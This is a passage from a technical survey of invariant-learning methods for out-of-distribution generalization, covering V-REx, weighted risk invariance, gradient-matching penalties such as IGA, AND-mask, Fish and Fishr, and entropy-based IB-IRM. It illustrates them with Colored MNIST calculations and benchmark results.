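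The non-linear construction also applies to this penalty, with no extra condition. It uses a predictor that matches the invariant predictor on almost all training inputs and ERM on the remaining share $p$. The invariant predictor has the same error rate in every environment of this model, so the constructed predictor's error rates all lie within an interval of width $p$, and their variance is at most $p^2/4$. In the example with 1,000 spurious dimensions, $p$ is about 3 in 100 trillion and the variance is below $2\times10^{-28}$, so no practical value of $\beta$ would make the penalty noticeable. As with IRM, the result does not show that training finds such a predictor.

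V-REx also shares IRMv1's weakness when a network fits every training example, because the risks are then all close to zero and therefore close to each other. Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST with ERM alone and found that both the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties eventually became very small. Applying the penalty too early is also harmful, because it pushes a network that has not yet learned useful features towards a constant output.

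The best results came from raising the penalty sharply after about 100 passes over the data, when the network had learned predictive features but had not begun to memorize. The proposed way to find this point is to watch for when accuracy on held-out training data starts to lag behind training accuracy, which requires no test data. This guideline was based on Colored MNIST runs and had not been tried on another task.

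### Weighting the risks when invariant features shift

Risk can differ between environments even when the relation between the invariant features and the label stays the same. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, study cases where the share of inherently harder examples varies between environments. For example, smoking might have the same relation to lung cancer at every hospital, while the proportion of smokers differs.

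A version of Colored MNIST could have 10% label noise on some digits and 40% on others. The digits with 10% noise would make up 80% of the first environment and 20% of the second. Colour would not match the label 10% of the time in the first environment and 20% of the time in the second, regardless of the digit.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the shape rule | 16% | 34% |
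| Error of the colour rule | 10% | 20% |
| Weighted error of the shape rule | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Weighted error of the colour rule | 0.032 | 0.064 |

The colour rule has a lower average error than the shape rule and a smaller difference in error between environments, so it has the lower V-REx objective at every $\beta$.

The remedy, shown in the last two rows, is to weight each example by how common its invariant features are in the *other* environment. In environment 1, easy digits have a share of 0.8 and a weight of 0.2, and hard digits have a share of 0.2 and a weight of 0.8. The shape rule's weighted error is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.08. In environment 2, the shares and weights swap, so the error is again 0.08. The colour rule's weighted errors still differ between environments.

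In general, let $p_e(x_{\text{inv}})$ be the density of the invariant features in environment $e$. The weighted risk is

$$R^{e,e'}(f)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[p_{e'}(X_{\text{inv}})\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

If $f$ uses only invariant features, its expected loss at a given $x_{\text{inv}}$ is the same in both environments. The weighted risk $R^{e,e'}$ is the integral of that loss multiplied by $p_e(x_{\text{inv}})\,p_{e'}(x_{\text{inv}})$, so it equals $R^{e',e}$. *Weighted risk invariance* (WRI) therefore adds to the ordinary risk a penalty on the squared difference between $R^{e,e'}$ and $R^{e',e}$ for every pair of environments. With uniform weights, this penalty reduces to the V-REx penalty.

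Wong and colleagues prove that a linear regression model with equal weighted risks across environments must give every spurious feature a coefficient of zero, if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. The method therefore corrects for unequal difficulty without reducing the number of environments needed. The theorem excludes degenerate cases, such as weights that are all zero. They prove that such cases have probability zero when the weights are ratios of densities, but only conjecture this for other weights, including the plain densities they use in practice. They prefer plain densities because ratios can become very large where the denominator is small.

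The method is circular because computing the weights requires the invariant features that training is supposed to find. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between fitting a density model to each environment's learned representation with the predictor fixed, and training the predictor with the density models fixed. They offer no guarantee that this converges. If the estimated densities do not overlap, the penalty is zero and training reduces to ERM, so they add a term to the objective to encourage overlap.

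They tested the method on two modified versions of Colored MNIST. Label noise depended on the digit in both versions, and in one of them the mix of digits also differed between environments. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Same digit mix | Different digit mix |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| IRM | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| WRI | 75.1 | 74.7 |

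V-REx lost nine points when the mix of digits differed between environments, while WRI lost almost none. In a simplified version with only two features, digit and colour, both penalties were zero for the digit predictor when the mix was the same. When the mix differed, the WRI penalty for the digit predictor was still zero, but the V-REx penalty was higher for the digit predictor than for the colour predictor.

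But WRI was also almost eight points ahead when the mix was the same, a case where both penalties favour the digit, so part of its advantage must have another source. Wong and colleagues chose the settings with validation data from the test environment, so these results share the limitation of the original Colored MNIST comparison. On ordinary image collections, all the methods performed similarly.

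IRM does worse on the second dataset for a different reason. The invariant predictor still satisfies IRM's constraint, but a shift in the invariant features can make violations harder to detect in a limited sample. IRMv1 averages the gradient over a whole environment, so a violation confined to a small part of the data barely changes that average. In a simulation with a large shift, WRI quickly converged to an invariant classifier as the sample grew, while IRM continued to select a spurious one.

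WRI does not help when the label noise changes between environments. In the regression problem, the causal predictor's expected squared error at any value of $X_1$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so its weighted risks differ by a factor of two. IRM has the advantage there because it compares only average outcomes.

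## Matching gradients across environments

V-REx compares one number per environment, the risk. Gradient matching compares a whole vector. For a model with weights $\theta$, the gradient

$$g_e=\nabla_\theta R^e(\theta)$$

gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the risk in environment $e$, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. A model that recognises cows by their shape should need similar corrections whichever country the photographs come from, while a model that relies on grass should need different ones. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) puts this in causal terms: a model that is invariant in a strong sense has matching gradients in every environment, so making the gradients match should encourage invariance.

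In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the ideal predictor's gradients do not all match across the training environments. Suppose the predictors have the form $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, where $X_1$ is shape and $X_2$ is colour, and the loss is half the squared error. At the ideal predictor, $0.5X_1$, the gradient for the shape weight is zero in both environments. But the gradient for the colour weight is −0.6 in one and −0.45 in the other, because using some colour would lower the risk in both, and by more where colour is more reliable.

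### Penalizing the variance of gradients

*Inter-environment gradient alignment* (IGA) comes from Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* With $\bar g$ for the average gradient over $m$ environments, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m R^e(\theta-\alpha\bar g)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m\|g_e-\bar g\|^2.$$

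The penalty is the variance of the gradients, summed over all the weights. The risk term applies to the model after one further gradient step of size $\alpha$. This step comes from the derivation, in which each environment's best predictor is treated as the shared model after one gradient step on that environment's data. The difference between these predictors and the shared one is then roughly proportional to the gradient variance.

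With two environments, $g_1-g_2$ is the gradient of the risk gap $R^1-R^2$. V-REx penalizes the gap itself, while IGA penalizes its sensitivity to small changes in the weights. On two-bit Colored MNIST, the gap is proportional to $w_2(0.5w_1-1)$. It is zero if $w_2=0$ or $w_1=2$, but its gradient is zero only if both hold. The gradients therefore match only at $2X_1$, whose outputs are four times too large. A gradient step with $\alpha=1$ turns this predictor into the ideal one, $0.5X_1$. In a regression example from Koyama and Yamaguchi, the gradients also match at $2X_1$, and a step of 0.5 turns it into the correct answer, $X_1$.

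Later users often leave the step out. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), for example, adds the gradient variance directly to the ordinary risks. On two-bit Colored MNIST this would still give the right classes, but with inflated outputs. In a regression problem the predictions would be wrong.

The IRMv1 penalty also uses gradients, but it tests something different. If $\omega$ is the vector of last-layer weights, the chain rule gives

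$$\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot f)=\omega\cdot\nabla_\omega R^e.$$

IRMv1 requires each environment's gradient to have no component along the current last-layer weights. IGA requires the whole gradient to be the same in every environment, but it need not be zero. If the gradients match and their average is zero, then each gradient is zero, and so is the IRMv1 penalty.

The IRMv1 and IGA penalties differ in the example where IRMv1 prefers a predictor that uses colour, $0.625X_1+0.33X_2$. Its gradients are $(-0.016,\,0.031)$ in one environment and $(-0.043,\,0.081)$ in the other. Both gradients are perpendicular to the weights, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The IGA penalty is positive because the gradients differ. They match only at $1.25X_1$, and a step of size 1 turns this predictor into $0.8X_1$, which the full IRM constraint selects.

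Koyama and Yamaguchi also give a sufficient condition for an invariant predictor to be the best choice for the worst environment. Every possible environment must have a modified version in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the modified version could show the same dog, in the same light and wind, in front of a green screen. Training data cannot confirm this condition because it applies to the whole range of possible environments.

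Their main experiments used Colored MNIST and an extended version with a blue channel. In images with blue, the label disagrees with the digit's shape 75% of the time instead of the usual 25%, so a good predictor has to use both the shape and whether blue is present. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in per cent, across the training and test environments.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Extended version |
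|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.2 | 17.6 |
| IRM | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| IGA | 62.0 | 59.4 |
| Best rule using shape alone | 75 | 25 |
| Best invariant rule | 75 | 75 |

IGA's improvement over IRM is small on the original problem and large on the extended one, where IGA must have used blue to do better than the shape rule. On four linear test problems with five or ten environments, however, IGA's error was always within three percentage points of ERM's.

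The method is also hard to scale. Gradients from small batches differ by chance, which inflates the variance. Koyama and Yamaguchi could train good predictors only by computing each gradient on the full dataset, which they say kept them from using larger image collections such as CIFAR-10.

### Updating only where the signs agree

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, leave the objective alone and change the update. They compare ordinary training to learning chess from two second-hand puzzle books, one with arrows printed on the solutions and one with handwritten answers. A reader can solve every puzzle by learning both shortcuts, and averaging the gradients allows a network to do the same. The *AND-mask* keeps a component of the average gradient only if enough environments agree on its sign:

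$$m_j=1\ \text{ if }\ \Big|\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m\mathrm{sign}(g_{e,j})\Big|\ge\tau,\qquad m_j=0\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

Training multiplies component $j$ of the average gradient by $m_j$. With ten environments and $\tau=0.6$, the component must have the same sign in at least eight of them. The method assumes that an invariant feature pushes a weight in the same direction in every environment, while shortcuts push it in different directions. It also needs a fair number of environments, because unrelated gradients all have the same sign half the time with two environments but only once in 512 with ten.

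The main test was a synthetic problem in which two interlocking spirals gave the label in every environment. Another 32 input dimensions held a shortcut, a separate random pattern for each environment that also identified the label perfectly. A straight boundary through the shortcut dimensions could classify all the training data, while separating the spirals required a more complicated one. At test time, the shortcut dimensions were random and no longer indicated the label. With 32 environments, the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, but IRM and several standard regularizers did not. Without the mask, training succeeded only once there were 1,024 environments.

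The mask works on these shortcuts because their directions are unrelated across environments. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, colour predicts the label in the same direction in both training environments and differs only in strength. In the two-bit version, with all weights at zero, the gradients for shape and colour are $(-0.5,-0.8)$ in one environment and $(-0.5,-0.6)$ in the other. The signs agree, so the mask lets both components through. The colour weight then grows at least until its gradient reaches zero in the environment where colour is less reliable. At every point where masked training can stop, the colour weight is at least 0.49 and the shape weight is at most 0.35, so the predicted class still follows colour.

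Results from trained networks support this. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) compares the methods on the version of Colored MNIST in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite. The AND-mask reached 58.6% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for ERM and 67.7% for IRM.

The mask also depends on how the inputs are coded. In the linear test problems that Koyama and Yamaguchi ran, its error was at most 1% when each input coordinate was either invariant or spurious. When a matrix mixed the coordinates without losing information, the error rose to around 50%. After mixing, each weight affects both kinds of feature, so blocking individual weights no longer separates them.

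Parascandolo and colleagues suggest that the method may not need labelled environments, because each example can count as its own environment. If grass appears in only 80% of cow pictures, it is already inconsistent across examples, so a second dataset with a different percentage is unnecessary. They acknowledge that this is a much stricter form of invariance than IRM's and could discard the features of cows if some pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow. Colored MNIST has this problem, since shape matches the label in 75% of the training images and colour in 85%. At the start of training, any threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 would therefore block shape and keep colour.

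### Rewarding aligned gradients

If two environments' gradients point in similar directions, a step that helps one also helps the other. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, therefore subtract the average inner product between pairs of gradients from the risk:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m R^e(\theta)-\gamma\,\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}g_i\cdot g_j.$$

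Minimizing this directly requires second derivatives. *Fish* is a cheaper algorithm that approximates it:

1. Copy the current weights.
2. Go through the environments in random order, taking one ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha$ on a batch from each and updating the copy every time.
3. Move the original weights part of the way towards the copy.

The inner product enters through the order of the steps. After a step on environment 1, the gradient for environment 2 is approximately $g_2-\alpha H_2g_1$, where $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R^2$. Averaged over both orders, the total movement is

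$$-\alpha(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\big(H_2g_1+H_1g_2\big).$$

The first term is ordinary training. The bracket in the second is the gradient of $g_1\cdot g_2$, so the copy also moves towards a larger inner product. Shi and colleagues prove that the direction of this extra movement converges to the direction of that gradient as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

The objective can favor a model that fits badly, a flaw that the algorithm partly hides. The inner product grows with the gradients' length as well as their alignment, and gradients are long where the model fits badly. Take a model with one weight $w$ whose risk is $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$, up to a constant, in both environments. The inner product is $(w-a)^2$, so for any $\gamma$ above ½ the objective falls without limit as $w$ moves away from its best value. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the inner-product term curves downwards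 in any direction, a stable solution becomes unstable at some finite $\gamma$. When Shi and colleagues optimized the objective directly, they normalized the inner product to keep the gradients from exploding. Fish avoids second derivatives but gives up direct control of $\gamma$.

The first test of Fish used a small linear problem in which the invariant feature was right 93% of the time in every environment. ERM's accuracy was 97% in training and 57% at test, while Fish's was 93% on both. Fish still gave each of the two spurious features from training half as much weight as the invariant one.

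In a larger test, a network had to tell squares from ovals, and each training environment had its own pair of colours, one for each shape. At test time, colour did not predict shape. Fish exceeded 90% test accuracy with ten or more environments, whereas ERM stayed near chance with up to 20 and reached 95% only with 40 or more. With ten environments, Fish's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% (chance) when the researchers grouped the training data at random instead of by environment, so its gain came from the environment labels.

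The group labels mattered much less on real photographs. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 34.3% with the true groups, 33.4% with random groups and 31.7% for ERM, and the difference between the first two is within the variation between runs. On VLCS, which combines four photograph datasets, all three were within 0.2 points of each other. Fish also did well on some other natural shifts, with 74.7% against ERM's 70.3% at detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital. But on wildlife photographs from 324 camera locations, it scored 22.0 against ERM's 31.0 on a measure that averages over species. Shi and colleagues attribute such failures to the large number of environments.

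### Matching the spread of individual gradients

An average gradient conceals how much the examples behind it disagree. Fishr, the method that Ramé and colleagues propose, compares this spread. If $g_{e,i}$ is the gradient for example $i$ of environment $e$, which has $n_e$ examples, the method computes a variance for each weight and penalizes differences between environments:

$$v_e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}(g_{e,i}-g_e)^2,\qquad \min_\theta\ \frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m R^e(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m\|v_e-\bar v\|^2.$$

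The square in the first formula applies to each component separately, and $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_e$.

Fishr's penalty is closely related to requiring equal risk across environments. With two classes and the logistic loss, the gradient for the last layer's constant term is the predicted probability minus the label. The average square of this gradient is the mean squared error, so if predictions are right on average in each environment, matching the gradient's variance across environments is the same as matching the mean squared errors, which is what V-REx does with squared error as the loss. The gradient for each of the other last-layer weights is the same difference multiplied by a feature, and Ramé and colleagues describe Fishr as a version of V-REx that adapts to the features.

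Their second argument concerns the shape of the loss surface. Suppose a small change in one weight raises the risk by 0.01 in one environment and by 0.2 in another. The first environment hardly constrains that weight, so the current solution probably combines separate strategies. Parascandolo and colleagues proposed a score for this kind of inconsistency, and Ramé and colleagues show that the score depends on the gap between the risks and on the ratio of the curvatures. The variance of the gradients is a good proxy for curvature, and on Colored MNIST the two had a cosine similarity above 0.99 after ERM training. The argument assumes that the solution is a local minimum in every environment, a strong assumption when the best use of colour differs between environments.

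The Colored MNIST test used the network and settings chosen for IRM and changed only the penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The last column is for test images without colour.

| Method | Training | Test | Greyscale test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Fishr, last layer only | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
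| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |

Fishr beat IRM with settings that favoured IRM, although those settings were chosen partly by test accuracy. The squared difference in risk between the two training environments was about 0.000004 with Fishr and 0.01 with ERM, as expected from Fishr's link to V-REx. ERM's result on greyscale images shows that its network had learned the digits' shapes about as well as the others, and that it failed at test because colour outweighed shape in its predictions.

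On photographs, Ramé and colleagues apply the penalty only to the last layer, because storing a separate gradient for every example and every weight would take too much memory. This adds 3% to 7% to training time. *Domain-Generalization to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes a variant that drops the comparison between environments and instead matches the gradient at the current weights to the gradient at slightly perturbed weights. This may favour flatter solutions, but it cannot detect that a correlation changes from one environment to another.

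### Mirror-image cues and uneven noise

In the colour-and-border example, the number of red cues has the same joint distribution with the label in both training environments. If a representation outputs only this number, the last layer's gradients have the same mean and variance in both. IGA and Fishr then impose no penalty, the AND-mask blocks nothing, and the gradients that Fish compares are perfectly aligned. The same is true if the representation also outputs shape. Wang and colleagues derive exact formulas for a model with one feature, and these also give IGA and Fishr penalties of zero whenever the relevant averages and variances of the feature and label match across environments.

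Penalties on earlier weights can detect more. Suppose a linear model has separate weights for colour and border. The best predictor based on the count alone gives each cue a weight of 0.47. The average gradient for the colour weight is −0.1 in one environment and +0.1 in the other, and the signs are reversed for the border weight. IGA penalizes this difference. Fishr does not, because the variance depends only on the square of the average gradient. The AND-mask has no effect, because the pooled gradient is already zero.

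Even for IGA, the gradient step can undo this advantage. The gradients also match for any predictor that adds a multiple of the count to twice the shape bit. From a weight of 2 on shape and 2.45 on each cue, a step of size 0.56 leads to ERM's linear predictor, which follows the two cues whenever they agree. This solution has zero penalty and the lowest possible training risk. The simplified version of IGA, which omits the step, does better here because a large penalty would lead it to twice the shape bit.

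Uneven noise causes a different failure, which IRM avoids. In the regression problem where a cause $X_1$ produces $Y$ and $Y$ produces an effect $X_2$, the predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has a risk gap proportional to

$$(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2.$$

This is stationary only at $a=0$ and $b=1$, so IGA with a large penalty puts all the weight on the effect, as V-REx does. The gradient step at best lowers that weight from 1 to 0.97. Fishr also favours the effect, because the gradient with respect to the weight on $X_1$ has variances of 100 and 400 in the two environments for the causal predictor, compared with 10 and 20 for the predictor that uses only the effect. The AND-mask can stop only where the weight on the effect is between 0.91 and 0.95, the range spanned by the best predictors for each environment. In this problem, similar training signals indicate similar noise, and the causal predictor's noise differs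 more between environments.

### Gradients near zero loss

When a network fits every training example almost perfectly, all its gradients approach zero. The gradients and their variances then match across environments, whichever features the network uses. Shi and colleagues point out that IGA becomes identical to ERM if the ERM solution is optimal in every training environment. They argue that Fish avoids this problem because it rewards alignment. However, the extra movement in Fish, $H_2g_1+H_1g_2$, is zero when both gradients are zero, so Fish cannot move a network away from a perfect fit either.

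Matching gradients can still affect which perfect fit a network reaches, because it can influence training early on, while the gradients are still large. In the test with squares and ovals, Fish and ERM both reached 100% training accuracy for every number of environments, but with ten environments only Fish had learned shape. The same is true of the spiral problem, where the shortcuts and the spirals both classify the training data perfectly.

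The AND-mask can also prevent a perfect fit. Parascandolo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with random labels, treating each image in a batch of 80 as its own environment. Without the mask, the network memorized the labels, but raising the mask's threshold even slightly soon stopped it. With the correct labels, the network learned and generalized with or without the mask. When a quarter of the labels were random, the masked network usually predicted the true class of the mislabelled images. Its test accuracy kept improving slowly, while test accuracy under ordinary training peaked and then fell.

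Fishr's results, like those of V-REx and IRMv1, depend on when the penalty is strengthened. On Colored MNIST, Ramé and colleagues raised it sharply after 190 passes over the data. On other datasets, the starting point also has to be tuned. If the penalty starts after the network has fitted its training data, the gradients are already close to zero, leaving little to compare.

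## Adding a second constraint to invariant risk minimization

V-REx and the gradient-matching methods replace IRM's condition. Several other proposals keep IRM's aim and add to its condition or restate it, usually to fix one particular failure. The most developed of them addresses pure covariate shift, where IRM has no advantage over ERM.

### When the invariant features determine the label

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call invariant features *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once those features are known, and *partially informative* if it does. In Colored MNIST, shape is only partially informative, because colour is assigned using the label after the random flips. If shape determined the label without any flips, it would be fully informative.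 Ahuja and colleagues believe that invariant features are fully informative in most human-labelled datasets, since annotators labelling animal photographs, for example, normally judge the animal and ignore the scenery. A blurred photograph, where the annotator has to guess from the background, would be an exception.

In linear regression, fully informative features make the problem easy, because ERM already finds the right weights. Linear classification is harder because the error rate depends only on which side of a boundary each example falls on. Suppose a shape bit $X_1$ always equals the label, and a colour bit $X_2$ matches it 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, with the label and both bits coded as $\pm1$. A classifier that predicts the sign of $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ makes no errors in either environment whenever $w_1>|w_2|$. It is then optimal in both, which is all that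 the IRM constraint requires, and adding more environments of the same kind would not exclude it.

Using some colour does no harm while colours stay within their training range. But in a new environment with stronger colours, the classifier $X_1+0.5X_2$ gives an image with $X_1=1$ and $X_2=-5$ a score of −1.5 and the wrong label. Ahuja and colleagues prove more generally that ERM and IRM succeed if every combination of features at test also occurs in training, and that they can fail if the spurious features leave their training range.

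If the invariant features leave their training range, no method can guarantee success. When the two classes form separate clusters in the training data, many boundaries fit through the gap equally well, and a new environment may contain examples on which they disagree. Ahuja and colleagues therefore assume *support overlap*, meaning that every value of the invariant features at test also occurs in some training environment, though perhaps with a different frequency. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) shows that a weaker assumption can be enough, namely that every boundary that is optimal for the invariant features in training is also optimal at test. This can hold even for examples far from the training data.

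In these theorems, risk is the error rate. Networks train on smoother losses, which may be lower for one error-free classifier than for another. In the two-bit example, gradient descent eventually reaches the classifier that ignores colour, but Ahuja and colleagues point out that it does so very slowly and that there is no such guarantee for other problems.

### Penalizing entropy

The proposed remedy comes from the *information bottleneck* principle, which is to compress the input as much as possible while keeping what predicts the label. Entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a variable, measures how much information the model's output contains. The table shows the entropy of three scores from the example above.

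| Score | Training errors | Entropy, environment 1 | Entropy, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1+0.5X_2$ | none | 1.47 bits | 1.72 bits |
| $X_1$, shape alone | none | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| $X_2$, colour alone | 10% and 20% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Shape alone has the lowest entropy of the scores that make no errors. The mixed score takes four values instead of two, and its extra entropy comes from colour, which does not help predict the label.

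*Information bottleneck IRM* (IB-IRM) selects the predictor with the least entropy among those that satisfy the IRM constraint and predict well enough:

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} H^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1m\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le r,\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

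Here $H^e$ is the entropy of the output in environment $e$, $m$ is the number of training environments and $r$ is the highest acceptable average risk. Without the last constraint, the method is called IB-ERM and does not use environment labels.

Theorem 4 of the paper covers both kinds of problem. For linear classification with fully informative features, it assumes support overlap, a gap between the classes, and spurious features that are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise. Under these assumptions, IB-ERM and IB-IRM generalize, while ERM and IRM fail. The theorem sets no minimum number of environments in this case, so the entropy term removes the need for many of them. For linear regression with partially informative features, IRM and IB-IRM generalize while ERM and IB-ERM fail, but the theorem requires more than twice as many environments as input dimensions.

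Since entropy is hard to optimize, Ahuja and colleagues penalize the variance of the output instead. Among continuous distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so a low variance limits the entropy. The training objective is IRMv1's plus this term:

$$\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2+\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\Big].$$

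In the two-bit example, the variance term helps by speeding up training. With the exponential loss, a smooth loss for classification, ordinary training (ERM) enlarges the weights indefinitely, and the colour weight shrinks only slowly relative to the total. The variance term creates a finite optimum where the colour weight is exactly zero. In one setting, where colour matches shape 90% of the time on average, Ahuja and colleagues calculate that when the colour weight has fallen to 0.1% of the shape weight with the variance term, it would still be at least 9% under ERM.

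The next table gives test accuracy in per cent. The first two rows come from a simulated version of the cow and camel problem.

| Dataset | Invariant features | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cows and camels, 3 environments | Full | 58 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| Simulated cows and camels, 6 environments | Full | 63 | 98 | 54 | 57 |
| Colored MNIST without label noise | Full | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
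| Original Colored MNIST | Partial | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | Full (assumed) | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO (everyday objects) | Full (assumed) | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The entropy term helps where the theory predicts, but IB-ERM's 50% on the original Colored MNIST is no better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when nobody knows which kind of problem they face. That advice looks weaker given the second row, where adding the IRM penalty to the entropy term reduced accuracy from 98% to 57%. They suggest better tuning would help on COCO, but tuning is already one of IRM's main difficulties.

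### Where the entropy term fails

Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that criticisms of the IRMv1 penalty also apply to their objective. One of these is the two-bit failure, where IRMv1 prefers the predictor $0.625X_1+0.33X_2$ to the shape predictor $0.8X_1$. With squared loss, the variance term cannot repair it. The scaling condition makes the mean squared output $V$ equal to the mean product of output and label, so the average risk is $\tfrac12(1-V)$. The outputs have mean zero, which makes $V$ their variance, and the objective becomes

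$$\tfrac12(1-V)+\gamma V=\tfrac12+(\gamma-\tfrac12)V.$$

If $\gamma$ is below ½, the predictor that uses colour wins because it has the largest $V$, 0.68, compared with 0.64 for shape alone. If $\gamma$ is above ½, the predictor that always outputs zero wins because it has the smallest $V$, 0. No value of $\gamma$ singles out the shape predictor.

Having too few environments remains a problem when the invariant features are partially informative. In the colour-and-border example, one rule predicts label 1 only if both cues are red. Like the number of red cues, this rule satisfies the IRM constraint, and it makes fewer training errors than the shape rule. Its entropy is also lower, 0.95 bits instead of 1 bit, so the entropy term favours it even though it fails at test.

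Deng and Jia construct two examples in which IB-IRM fails without this coincidence. In the more realistic one, the invariant feature takes six equally common values, −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4, and its sign determines the label. The spurious feature is +1 or −1 in one environment and +0.5 or −0.5 in the other, and its sign also matches the label perfectly. Its entropy is 1 bit, compared with 2.6 for the invariant feature, so IB-IRM selects the spurious feature. When that feature's sign reverses at test, every prediction is wrong. In their other example, IB-IRM makes 50% errors at test, but each training environment contains only one class apart from label noise, which is less likely in practice.

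This objection is serious because backgrounds are often simpler than animals. Theorem 4 avoids it by assuming that the spurious features are noisy copies of the invariant ones, so that using them always adds entropy. A background that is simple and almost perfectly predictive violates that assumption. Deng and Jia's own method adds counterfactual supervision, which tells the learner what label an input would have if some of its features were different. They prove that it recovers the invariant features in linear classification, even from a single environment and without support overlap. However, someone has to supply the counterfactual labels, which provide the information that would otherwise come from extra environments.

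### Combining the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties

In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen and colleagues fix the two-bit failure by training on the variance of the risks, which is V-REx's penalty, as well as the average risk and the IRMv1 penalty. Without the variance, no choice of weights on the other two losses can select the shape predictor, because the colour predictor also has zero IRMv1 penalty and has a lower average risk. Adding the variance favours the shape predictor, whose risks vary less.

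Together, the two penalties exclude colour. If the IRMv1 penalty is zero, the risk in each environment is ½ minus half the mean product of output and label, so equal risks require equal mean products. For the predictor $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, the mean product is $w_1a+w_2b_e$. Since $b_e$ differs between environments, $w_2$ has to be zero. A zero IRMv1 penalty then leaves only $w_1=0$ and $w_1=a=0.8$, and the risk term selects the second. Chen and colleagues prove this for squared and logistic loss, and two environments with different colour noise are enough. Their proof covers predictors whose output changes sign when both bits do. For squared loss, other predictors can also satisfy both conditions, but the shape predictor has the lowest risk of all those that do.

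A weighted sum of three losses has two penalty weights to tune. It also cannot reach every *Pareto optimal* solution, meaning one where no loss can be lowered without raising another. Chen and colleagues therefore train with ERM first, then use an algorithm that readjusts the weights at every step to move the losses toward a fixed ratio. They usually set this ratio so that the IRMv1 penalty is $10^{10}$ times smaller than the average risk and the variance is $10^{12}$ times smaller.

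On images with the two-bit noise rates, the Pareto method reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the weighted sum of IRMv1 and V-REx and 82.9% for V-REx alone. On the original Colored MNIST, the figures were 69.2%, 65.8% and 68.6%. The advantage over V-REx is within the variation between runs. The methods differed more clearly on a regression problem where the target was $\sin(X_1)+1$, a second variable was irrelevant, and the two training environments covered different regions of the plane. With normally distributed samples, the predictions of IRMv1, V-REx and their weighted sum all depended heavily on the irrelevant variable, while the Pareto method almost eliminated this dependence.

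V-REx alone solves the two-bit problem, so the IRMv1 penalty needs another justification. Chen and colleagues give an empirical one. They kept the colour noise at 10% in one Colored MNIST environment, and as they moved the other environment's rate towards it, V-REx's accuracy dropped more sharply than IRMv1's. They argue that the variance of the risks provides almost no gradient when the environments are similar, especially when small batches make the estimates noisy, whereas the IRMv1 penalty still provides a gradient.

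The two-bit calculation only partly supports this explanation. The table gives both penalties under squared loss for the best predictor that uses colour alone.

| Colour noise in the two environments | IRMv1 penalty | Variance of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0.0098 | 0.0049 |
| 10% and 11% | 0.00012 | 0.00006 |

Both penalties shrink with the square of the difference between the environments, so their ratio stays the same. IRMv1 still has a gradient when the environments are identical, but that gradient only corrects the overall scale of the outputs and does not distinguish colour from shape. The difference that Chen and colleagues observed may therefore come more from how networks train than from what the penalties can detect.

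The joint objective does not reduce the number of environments needed when there are several spurious features. In the colour-and-border example, the predictor that combines the number of red cues with shape satisfies both conditions exactly.

### Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty

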